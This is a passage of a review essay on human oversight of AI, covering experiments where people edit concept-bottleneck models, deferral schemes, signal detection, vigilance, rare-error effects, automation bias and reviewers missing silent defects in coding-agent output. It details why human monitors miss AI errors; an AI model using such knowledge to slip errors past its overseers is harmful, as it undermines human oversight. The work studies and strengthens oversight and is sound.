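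Furby (2025) reports the clinicians' opinions in *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis on the same two experiments. A third questioned the concepts' usefulness or meaning, and one "didn't use the concepts at all". Another thought the system might help students or doctors outside dermatology. People who can already make the diagnosis may see no point in correcting a model's concept predictions, even though they are the best qualified to do so.

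Few edits changed the model's answer. Of the clinicians' 93 edits, 14 changed the predicted diagnosis, and 29 of the Blackjack players' 243 edits changed the model's answer. One reason is that many edits were small. Only 44 of the clinicians' edits switched a concept between absent and present. Furby and colleagues also suspect that the models gave little weight to the concepts people chose to edit. They cite an earlier experiment in which a model that used the bird features people thought relevant did worse than one that used its own selection.

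### Which values people changed

Bogani and colleagues compared each edit with the concept's true value. In the email study, participants changed 22% of the values that the model had wrong and 9% of those it had right. With the birds, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. They could evidently tell wrong values from right ones to some extent, and did so better when the concept was a visible feature, such as a striped chest, than when it was the "operational tone" of an email.

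These rates include people who never edited. Those who did edit changed more of the wrong values, but still only about 34% for emails and 51% for birds.

The rates also hide a problem, because a model usually gets far more concepts right than wrong. A participant who classifies ten emails sees 60 concept values. If 6 of them are wrong, the email rates give

6 × 0.22 ≈ 1.3 edits to wrong values

54 × 0.09 ≈ 4.9 edits to right values

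Only about one edit in five would be a correction, and the list would end with between nine and ten wrong values instead of six. The bird rates give 2.0 edits to wrong values and 2.7 to right ones, which would leave nearly seven wrong. In general, if a share w of the values is wrong, and people change wrong values at rate q and right ones at rate s, their edits improve the list only when

w × q > (1 − w) × s

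This requires the model to get more than 29% of its concepts wrong for emails and more than 13% for birds. As with whole decisions, editors have to be more selective when the model is better.

However, an edit to a correct value may be a test of the model rather than a mistake. Bogani and colleagues told participants that they could click on a concept to see whether the label would change, and a second click restored the model's value. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as a correction if the person edited that concept only once and moved the slider to within 0.1 of either end, and as exploratory otherwise. By that rule, 45 of the clinicians' 93 edits and 160 of the players' 243 were exploratory. The split is rough because the researchers inferred people's motives from how they moved the slider. But players also returned the slider to about where it had been in 60 cases, which suggests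 that they were often only testing the model.

Exploration may also fade with practice. In the Blackjack study, people made fewer edits to concepts the model had right over the 14 games, apart from a spike in the second-to-last game, while their edits to concepts it had wrong stayed at about two per case. Ten emails may be too few for people to get past the exploratory stage.

Some of the remaining edits reflect honest disagreement about what a concept means. When two of the researchers independently labelled the study's items, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email ones. A participant who switched off "time pressure" for a mildly impatient email might reasonably have judged that the concept didn't apply.

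### Whether the decisions improved

In the clinicians' study, the concept lists were about as accurate after the edits as before, or more accurate. Furby reports that with the weaker Blackjack model, edits raised precision (the share of concepts marked as present that were present) by 15 to 20%. With the stronger model, precision fell, as one would expect when people experiment with a list that is almost entirely right.

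Better concept values did not reliably lead to better diagnoses. Clinicians who edited were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't 78.0%. There was no group without the model, so nobody can say whether the model helped these clinicians at all. The Blackjack results are more varied:

| What the player had | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
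| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, player edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts, player never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, player edited | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, player never edited | 83.4% | 83.5% |

Seeing the concepts improved play significantly (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test), but editing them did not (p = 0.195 against the players who could have edited but never did). The figures suggest that editing helps when the model is poor and distracts when it is good, which fits the arithmetic above. But each group had 13 players, so the rows for people who edited are based on about six players each.

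The larger study by Bogani and colleagues gives firmer figures. Its bird results also let readers compare the items the model got right with those it got wrong.

| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds the model had right | Birds the model had wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
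| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures can be calculated from the other columns because the model was right about eight of every ten birds. Rounding could shift them by four or five percentage points.

All three kinds of support improved accuracy on emails. With birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support. The group that could edit did not do significantly better in either task than the group that could only read the concepts or the group that saw only the label. This comparison is the most trustworthy in either experiment because the researchers decided who could edit.

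The last two columns show where the gain came from. Support made people more likely to be right when the model was right. On the birds that the model had wrong, people with the edit control seem to have done no better than people who had never seen the model's answer, and perhaps somewhat worse. In the accounting from the first section, the model's own accuracy is a = 0.80, the disruption rate is d = 0.11 and the correction rate is k = 0.60:

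0.80 × 0.89 + 0.20 × 0.60 ≈ 0.83

The team therefore beat the model by three percentage points. But k and d here describe the participants' final answers, and participants could overrule the model without editing, so the edit control may not account for all of the 60%.

When the model got an email wrong, people who could read the concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. A list of concepts can therefore help people notice errors even when they cannot edit the list. In the bird task, reading might also do as well as editing because the instructions explained which features point to which species. A participant who saw stripes on a chest that the model had called plain had good evidence for a Savannah sparrow and could choose that answer without editing the concept.

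Editing also had less room to improve predictions in the email task. Given the correct values of all six concepts, the bird model's predictor classified every test image correctly, because the researchers had picked concepts that separate the two species. The email predictor classified about 93% of the test emails correctly with the correct concept values and 92.3% with the model's own, so even perfect edits would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Bogani and colleagues attribute the weak email results to vague concepts and to people's confidence in their own judgment of emails. They may be right, but edits that could barely improve the predictions would produce the same result.

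### The people who chose to edit

Bogani and colleagues found a benefit from editing in one analysis. When they excluded the 30 people in the bird study who had never made an edit, the editing group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The difference from the label-only group's 79% was then barely significant (p = 0.049). Participants were also right more often on birds for which they made an edit (88%) than on the rest (79%).

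People decided for themselves whether to edit, so those who did may have been more careful or more interested in birds, and would then have done better even without the control. The label-only group still included its careless members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole gain, because leaving out the non-editors in the email study did not produce a comparable improvement.

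Their supplementary tables weaken that defence. With emails, the editing group's odds of a right answer were 1.65 times those of people without support, and 2.04 times after the exclusion, though this did not make the group significantly better than label-only. With birds, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69. Yet participants were no more accurate on the emails they edited (82%) than on the others (83%). If the people who edit do better even though their edits don't help, they were probably better participants to begin with.

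The bird study also excluded more people from the label-only group than from the editing group. Of the 196 people excluded for failing attention checks, 38 were in the label-only group and 9 were in the editing group. This may have left the label-only group more attentive on average, which would hide some of the benefit of editing. The results did not change when the researchers analyzed only the first 400 recruits, who were all randomly assigned. But those recruits went through the same attention checks, so that analysis does not remove the imbalance.

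A better experiment would randomly assign participants to two groups, requiring one to check the concepts and forbidding the other to change them. This would measure what editing achieves when people do it, and a separate trial could measure how often people edit unprompted.

### Trust after editing

The option to edit had little effect on how much people said they trusted the model. Overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups with support in either of Bogani and colleagues' tasks. On one questionnaire item, however, people who had actually edited agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a human novice, and having just corrected the model, they had reason to think less of it. On a seven-point scale, their median ratings were 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds.

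In the bird task, people who could edit were also more confident in their own answers than people without support. An exploratory analysis covered birds that the model had classified correctly despite getting some concepts wrong. As the number of wrong concepts grew, people who could only read the concepts seemed more inclined to reject the model's answer, while people who could edit them did not. If this holds up, editing has a benefit that accuracy alone doesn't measure, since it lets people see that a mistake about one feature doesn't change the model's conclusion. The evidence is thin, because no bird had more than two wrong concepts and neither trend was significant on its own.

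Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often clinicians agreed with the model. Clinicians chose the model's diagnosis on 82% of the images they didn't edit. On the images they did edit, they agreed with its first diagnosis 66% of the time, which is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped clinicians trust the model about as much as it deserved. But clinicians may have edited the images on which they already disagreed with the model. Similar rates also don't show good judgment, because a doctor could agree with the model on seven images out of ten and still reject some of its right answers and accept its wrong ones.

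The Blackjack players, by contrast, were slightly more willing to follow a suggestion they had helped produce. On the roughly 60 moves for which they made edits, they chose the model's first suggestion 46 times and its last one 50 times. With the stronger model, this greater willingness did not make them more accurate, and Furby and colleagues warn that it can turn into over-trust.

### Edits by people who are unsure

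Many mistaken edits come from people who know they are guessing, for example when a bird's tail is hidden behind a branch or a shadow on an X-ray may or may not be a lesion. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when people can express this uncertainty by entering a probability for a concept instead of switching it on or off. The model then uses that probability as the concept's value.

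Even an honest answer of this kind can do harm. If a model gives "white wings" a score of 0.9 and the wings are white, a person who is 60% sure replaces a good value with a worse one. The predictor may also respond badly to 0.6 if it was trained only on zeros and ones. In simulations with handwritten digits and chest X-rays, Collins and colleagues found that edits helped much less when they contained some uncertainty, including in models that had responded well to fully certain edits. Training on uncertain concept labels restored part of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in the training data was also harmful.

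They then studied uncertainty that people had actually expressed. The crowdworkers who labelled the CUB bird photographs had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These words have to be converted to numbers for a model, and the choice of numbers sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. The labels also don't show which alternatives a person was considering. Someone who is "probably" right about a beak's shape may be unsure between two shapes but certain that it is none of the others. When the researchers spread the doubt over all the shapes, edits became substantially less useful.

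Collins and colleagues asked 89 people to describe two birds each and to give a probability for every option they thought plausible. With 28 groups of concepts per bird, this produced 4,984 answers. About half of the photographs were ones the models tended to get wrong. Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, but partly because they correctly gave zero to rare options such as purple feathers. They set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. The researchers checked the answers against the average labels for each species, so some apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of an unusual or half-hidden bird.

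When these answers served as edits, some corrected wrong classifications and others made correct ones wrong. This happened even though an idealised rule, which no real system could use, picked the concepts most likely to help. Models trained on uncertain labels did better but still lost accuracy.

Designers have to choose between sliders and on-off switches, and both are imperfect. Bogani and colleagues allowed only on and off, because they thought a half-present striped chest would confuse people. They also criticise Furby and colleagues for using sliders on facts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten. But when a person is unsure, an on-off switch records their guess as a certainty. Collins and colleagues argue that forcing people to sound certain may be worse than accepting badly calibrated probabilities. A third button for "can't tell", which leaves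 the model's own score in place, would at least avoid overwriting a good value with a guess.

Human error in labeling training data can also weaken later edits. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that even moderate errors in the concept labels make a model less accurate and edits less effective.

### Letting the model ask for the edit

If people overlook wrong values and change right ones, the system could choose which values to ask them about. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) does this with *learning to defer*, in which a model learns both to answer and to recognise when a particular human would answer better. The paper adds an extra output, "ask the human", to the predictor for each concept and to the predictor for the final decision. When a predictor selects that output, the human's answer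 replaces the model's, even if the human is wrong.

Training requires a record of how the human answered past cases. A wrong value costs 1, whoever supplied it, and each question costs an extra λ, between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0.1 means that ten questions are as costly as one error. For a single concept, the expected cost is

1 − p_model if the model answers

1 − p_human + λ if the human answers

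where p_model is the chance that the model's best guess is right and p_human is the chance that the human is right on this case. The model should therefore ask when

p_human − λ > p_model

Suppose the model is 70% sure that a bird has a striped chest, and the expert is right about 85% of such photographs. With λ = 0.1, the model should ask the expert, because 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, which is more than 0.70. With λ = 0.2, it should not, because the result is only 0.65. Nobody can train a network directly on this loss, because it jumps between whole numbers instead of changing smoothly. Pugnana and colleagues use a smooth substitute and prove that, under certain conditions, minimising it also minimises the original loss.

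In the experiment with simulated robots, a fallible editor did harm by overwriting correct values. The deferral rule addresses this problem separately for each concept in each case. For example, an expert who judges beaks well but feathers poorly would get questions mainly about beaks.

After a first test on artificial data, Pugnana and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of small everyday images with real people's answers for the final category. For the 16 concepts, the researchers supplied the true values whenever the system queried them. These concepts are not enough to distinguish some categories, such as deer and cats. With no penalty for queries, the system reached 98.4% accuracy and still predicted the category itself for 82% of the images. Accuracy was 91.9% when it could query only the category and 90.7% when it could query only concepts. With the penalty set at λ = 0.5, the system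 made almost no queries and accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

For the test on CUB, the researchers generated fallible answers about the concepts from the original crowdworkers' stated uncertainty. The option to ask about concepts brought no advantage over a system that could ask only about the species, and concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring helps only when the human is better than the model. The result is discouraging for overseers, because ordinary people looking at ordinary photographs added little to a well-trained model's concept scores.

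Asking a human about a few concepts can still correct individual predictions. For one photograph of a sparrow partly behind grass, the system queried a simulated human about 5 of the 112 concepts, including the bill and the hidden underparts. Some of the answers were wrong, but together they changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one. Correcting all 112 concepts would have made the model more confident in that same prediction.

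As a form of oversight, the method can miss the model's confident mistakes, as can the rule that starts with the most uncertain concept. It also treats each concept separately and weights them all equally, so it may ask about a feature that doesn't affect the decision and skip one that would change it. No live person took part in the tests, and someone who knows that the model is unsure might answer differently from a crowdworker who labelled photographs years earlier.

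Experts also differ from each other and change over time. *DeCoDe* (2025) objects that many deferral systems treat the human as a safe fallback. It argues that people vary in expertise, thinking style and familiarity with the task, and that one policy for everyone can lower accuracy. Pugnana and colleagues allow for human error, but they assume a single expert and the same cost for every question. A hospital that trained the system on one radiologist's record would have to collect new answers when another radiologist took over.

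Deferral also shifts control over corrections from the person to the model. With an ordinary edit control, the person can review and change any concept on the list, but under deferral they can correct only the concepts the model selects. An interface can combine the two by highlighting the uncertain concepts and leaving the rest open to edits. However, Hippo's users edited a language model's reasoning mostly where the tool prompted them, which suggests that people would review the highlighted concepts and seldom look at the others. The choice of what to highlight would then largely determine which errors people correct.

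## Why overseers miss the errors they could correct

Overseers can only correct errors they notice. In the studies of concept editing, people left most of the model's wrong values unchanged, although all of them were on the screen. Psychologists have studied such misses since the Second World War, mostly in radar operators, X-ray readers and pilots, and attribute them to long periods of monitoring, rare targets, reliable machines and wrong advice.

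### Hits, misses and the reviewer's criterion

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies *signal detection theory* to how overseers detect errors. In this framework, a wrong decision is a signal that the reviewer has to pick out from among the right ones. Flagging a wrong decision is a *hit*, letting it pass is a *miss*, and flagging a right decision is a *false alarm*.

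Each case leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, and wrong decisions arouse more of it on average. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the gap between the average suspicion for wrong and for right decisions, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer flags a case. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

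c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Higher sensitivity allows more hits with fewer false alarms. A higher criterion reduces both.

The criterion explains why errors become harder to catch as a model improves, even if they look no different from before. Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 2 wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a share p of the decisions is wrong, the best criterion is

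c = ln((1 − p) / p) ÷ d′

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Best criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer can tell right from wrong equally well in all three rows. But when errors are rare, a mildly suspicious case is probably a right decision that looks odd, so the reviewer will be right more often by letting it pass. A careful reviewer can therefore have a low hit rate. If the better model also removes its conspicuous errors first, d′ falls too. At d′ = 1 and an error rate of 10%, a reviewer using the best criterion already misses more than 95% of the errors.

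A reviewer can lower the criterion when misses do more harm than false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at a 1% error rate is 0 again, and the hit rate returns to 84%. In 1,000 decisions, this reviewer would flag about 8 of the 10 errors along with 157 correct decisions. Only one flag in twenty would mark a real error, so a reviewer who edited every flagged decision without checking further would spoil far more decisions than they repaired.

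Incentives can shift real reviewers' criterion for flagging an error, even if they never calculate it. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers interpret what they see partly according to the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions. If an employer questions every override and seldom hears about misses, its reviewers will probably flag very little.

### Long watches

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In his best-known test, people watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their detection dropped clearly after the first half hour, a decline psychologists now call the *vigilance decrement*. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the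 decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research that followed in *The vigilance decrement*.

Researchers still disagree about why detection declines over time. Early experiments by Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory suggested that people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while others by Jane Mackworth and Taylor suggested that people become less sensitive to signals. Some of the evidence for falling sensitivity may be an artefact, because people raise almost no false alarms in many tests. A stricter criterion can then lower only the hits, which reduces d′, the measure of sensitivity, even if sensitivity has not changed. A third possibility is that people stop paying attention for a while and miss whatever appears. When researchers reanalysed a large online and laboratory data set with a method that allows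 for such lapses, evidence for lapses replaced the evidence for falling sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think that several causes operate at once and that it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity.

The dispute matters in practice because a break may fix a lapse in attention but won't correct a reviewer's belief that errors are very rare. That belief may also explain the rising criterion. On this account, people start a watch expecting more targets than there are, then report fewer until their reports match the true rate.

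The clock test resembles some kinds of oversight more than others because its signals were brief. In medical screening, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A person who checks a list of concepts or a written plan can likewise keep looking at it. Someone who watches an agent click through web pages is closer to the radar operator, since an error may be visible for only a second.

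### Rare errors

Targets that stay in view are still easy to miss if they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the founding experiment, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When the researchers cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

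*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. In most of them, 2% to 5% of the images in the rare-target condition contained a target. The criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, while sensitivity hardly changed. The shift was not reliably smaller in professional radiologists and security screeners than in novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the shifts were larger in less precise studies, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

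When targets are rare, people not only apply a stricter criterion but also search less thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is present. A reviewer of a 112-concept list could likewise stop reading after the first dozen entries.

Feedback makes the shift larger, at least when people get it after every image. Nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and Caruso and colleagues suggest that this teaches people to expect nothing. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count borderline cases as targets. Overseers of AI systems seldom learn at once whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how much they miss. But they may also start to fault borderline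 decisions that were right.

Attempts to solve the problem have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven measures, including slowing responses and pairing searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested catch trials, in which images with known cancers are slipped into the stream, and found that they gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each image. Planting known errors in a reviewer's queue could still be useful for measuring how many that reviewer catches.

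### Reliable systems and wrong advice

Human-factors researchers such as Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call the tendency to check automation less once it has proved reliable *complacency*. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report how 12 regular users of generative AI described it. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others considered it a sensible way to save effort, and checked closely only when the task was important. Several did not realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as a citation to an article that did not exist.

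Dissanayake and colleagues connect this with an older worry of the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice that would help them step in when the automation fails. One of the 12 users already felt their coding skills "getting rusty".

Complacent overseers do not look for evidence of an error, while those with *automation bias* accept the machine's suggestion even when contrary evidence is in plain view. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites early studies in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions in a simulator and radiologists to miss cancers.

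*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives an idea of the size of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
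|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right ones presumably helped the radiologists. But a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong advice significantly lowered accuracy compared with no advice.

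Attitudes towards AI also seem to matter. People who view AI more favourably tend to over-rely on it more, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that such views predict error detection better than demographic characteristics do.

Making overseers more suspicious in general does not solve the problem either. In-Mind reviews experiments on diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching in which people with an accurate AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, because they overrode it when it was right. Its explanations include people's wish to contribute something and their tendency to underrate the system. In signal detection terms, suspicion only lowers an overseer's criterion for overriding the AI, without improving their ability to tell its errors from its correct decisions. To catch more errors without overriding more correct decisions, an overseer needs better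 evidence about the case at hand.

### Programmers and a coding agent

In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues observed overseers looking for that evidence. Thirty-six people who knew Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a visible defect and one with a silent defect. Code with the visible defect failed an automatic check, and a comment explained what was wrong. Code with the silent defect broke a requirement but still passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read, edit and test the code, or question the agent, for as long as they liked.

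They readily found the visible defects but resolved only 28 of the 71 silent ones. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

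| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the defect in this way | 9 | 17 |
| Resolved the defect in any way | 10 | 18 |

Almost all participants checked something, but much of the checking could not have exposed the defect. In five cases, participants had the evidence in front of them but did not understand what it meant. Participants recognised the defect in only four of the 43 failures, so a better edit control would have prevented few of them.

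Participants seldom knew they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for failures as for successes. An organisation that asks reviewers to escalate cases they feel unsure about would therefore have learned of few of these defects.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with other ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict misses.

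Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on the ones they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so participants might still have missed those defects with five more minutes. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

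A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That one success may have restored their trust, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and the silent defect always came last in their rounds. If alertness had merely worn off, the success rate should have fallen to about 39%, the rate before any visible failure in the round, rather than to 9%. Chance or the order of the tasks probably accounts for some of the difference.

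The improvement between rounds, from 28% to 51%, rests on more cases. Before the second round, participants saw which of their first three solutions were faulty, and one concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Participants did not check more often afterwards, but they recognised more of the defects. Either the feedback or practice with the tasks may have caused this. The feedback did not make participants' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

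Resolution rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a different set of defects could have given a quite different total. Errors were also common, since the agent was wrong on four of the six tasks. With a more reliable agent, overseers would probably have caught an even smaller share of the errors, because they would have been more complacent and needed stronger evidence before flagging one.

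### Whether showing the steps helps

Showing a model's intermediate steps to overseers who lack evidence has helped in some experiments and made matters worse in others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. People may take a fluent explanation as a sign of competence and trust it instead of checking it.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a way to reconcile the results by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Its five studies, with 731 participants in total, found that explanations reduced overreliance more when they made the AI's mistake more obvious, and that people relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. According to *AI Watchdog*, an explanation helps only if checking it takes less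 effort than solving the task unaided. A striped chest meets this condition because an overseer can check it with a glance at the photograph, but the "operational tone" of an email does not, because judging it means reading the whole email.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked alone. Others also saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, either with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes.

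The detailed figures don't support that conclusion well. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation (25% to 31%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned in steps (80%) than when it gave a brief answer (75%). On cases where it was equally right or equally wrong with and without the steps, the steps brought no significant gain. A radiologist probably has to reread the scan to check a claim about it, so the written steps save little effort.

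The list of five was clearly harmful when its first entry was wrong. Radiologists chose that wrong entry 63% to 80% of the time. The list resembles one a clinician would draw up, and Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named options create an illusion of completeness. A concept list could have the same effect by drawing attention away from features it omits.

The layout of the steps may also matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error, and participants had to say which step, if any, was wrong.

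| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority choice among several chains | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

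The plan, which many agents show users for approval, was the most popular format but among the worst for locating errors.

The differences in false alarms are less certain, since 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two and five people. The tests also differed between formats, because only the subproblem and template formats had errors planted in questions about facts. Participants knew to look for errors, and the solutions were about four steps long. The 95.5% is therefore close to the best one could expect with plain reasoning, and is weak evidence of how a tired reviewer would do with pages of it.

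Breaking the work into parts that people can edit may help more than just displaying it. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which users were better at verifying and steering the result of a data analysis when they could edit its subgoals and assumptions. An assumption such as "exclude customers without a postcode" is quick to judge but might be very hard to detect in the finished chart.

### Making people judge first

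A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people think about a case before they can accept the machine's answer. The simplest version hides the answer until the person has given their own. According to *AI Watchdog*, such designs have reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the designs that worked best were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

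Ghosh and colleagues tried a milder version on AI plans. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, another answered what-if questions about changing a step, a third did both, and a control group did neither. According to the abstract, the assumptions questions reduced overreliance most effectively, but they did so only compared with the what-if questions. No forcing design differed significantly from the control group.

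The study's raw figures also conflict with its statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks. The assumptions group judged the drafts most accurately in the raw figures, but in the model it had less than half the control group's odds of a correct judgment. Correct judgments were less common on faulty drafts in the raw figures but more common in the model. A coding error could explain both reversals. Until someone resolves this, the study can't settle whether questions about a plan help people find its errors.

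Forcing can also fail outright. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Even when a form requires an independent judgment, a bored reviewer can fill it in without looking at the case.

An interface for editing concepts could use the plain form quite easily by showing the photograph first, letting the reviewer mark the chest as striped or plain, and only then revealing the model's value. Disagreements would stand out even if the model was confident, which the usual rules for selecting concepts cannot ensure. But the reviewer would have to do the model's work on every case, which would remove much of the reason for using the model.

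Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about one every 15 seconds. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades and on the kinds of answer they had learned the AI graded poorly. This takes less effort, but it leaves errors they don't suspect unchecked.

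## When the edit has to be made

An overseer who notices an error also has to correct it before the decision takes effect, which the factor t measures in the first section's accounting. How long they have depends on what the system does in the meantime. Suppose an AI agent is about to send $12,000 from a user's savings to the wrong credit card. Its developer could have set it up in three ways.

| Setting | If the overseer does nothing | What an edit can still change |
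|---|---|---|
| The decision waits for approval | No money moves | The whole decision, at the cost of a delay |
| The decision goes ahead unless someone stops it | The payment leaves at the deadline | The whole decision until the deadline, and only its consequences after that |
| Someone reviews the decision afterwards | The payment has already gone | The record, any effects that are reversible, and later decisions |

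Overseers have the most control when they must approve a decision before it takes effect, because even a slow correction comes in time. Some decisions can't wait for approval, and how much a later review helps depends on how much of the damage people can undo. A bank may return the money, and a wrong bird name in a database does little harm before someone fixes it, but nobody can undo a missed medical emergency.

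When a decision goes ahead unless stopped, the edit has to beat a deadline. If the system allows B seconds, t is the probability that

time to see the problem + time to understand it + time to edit + time to recompute ≤ B

This probability depends on the slowest people and the hardest cases, so many corrections can come too late even when the average reaction time is well below B.

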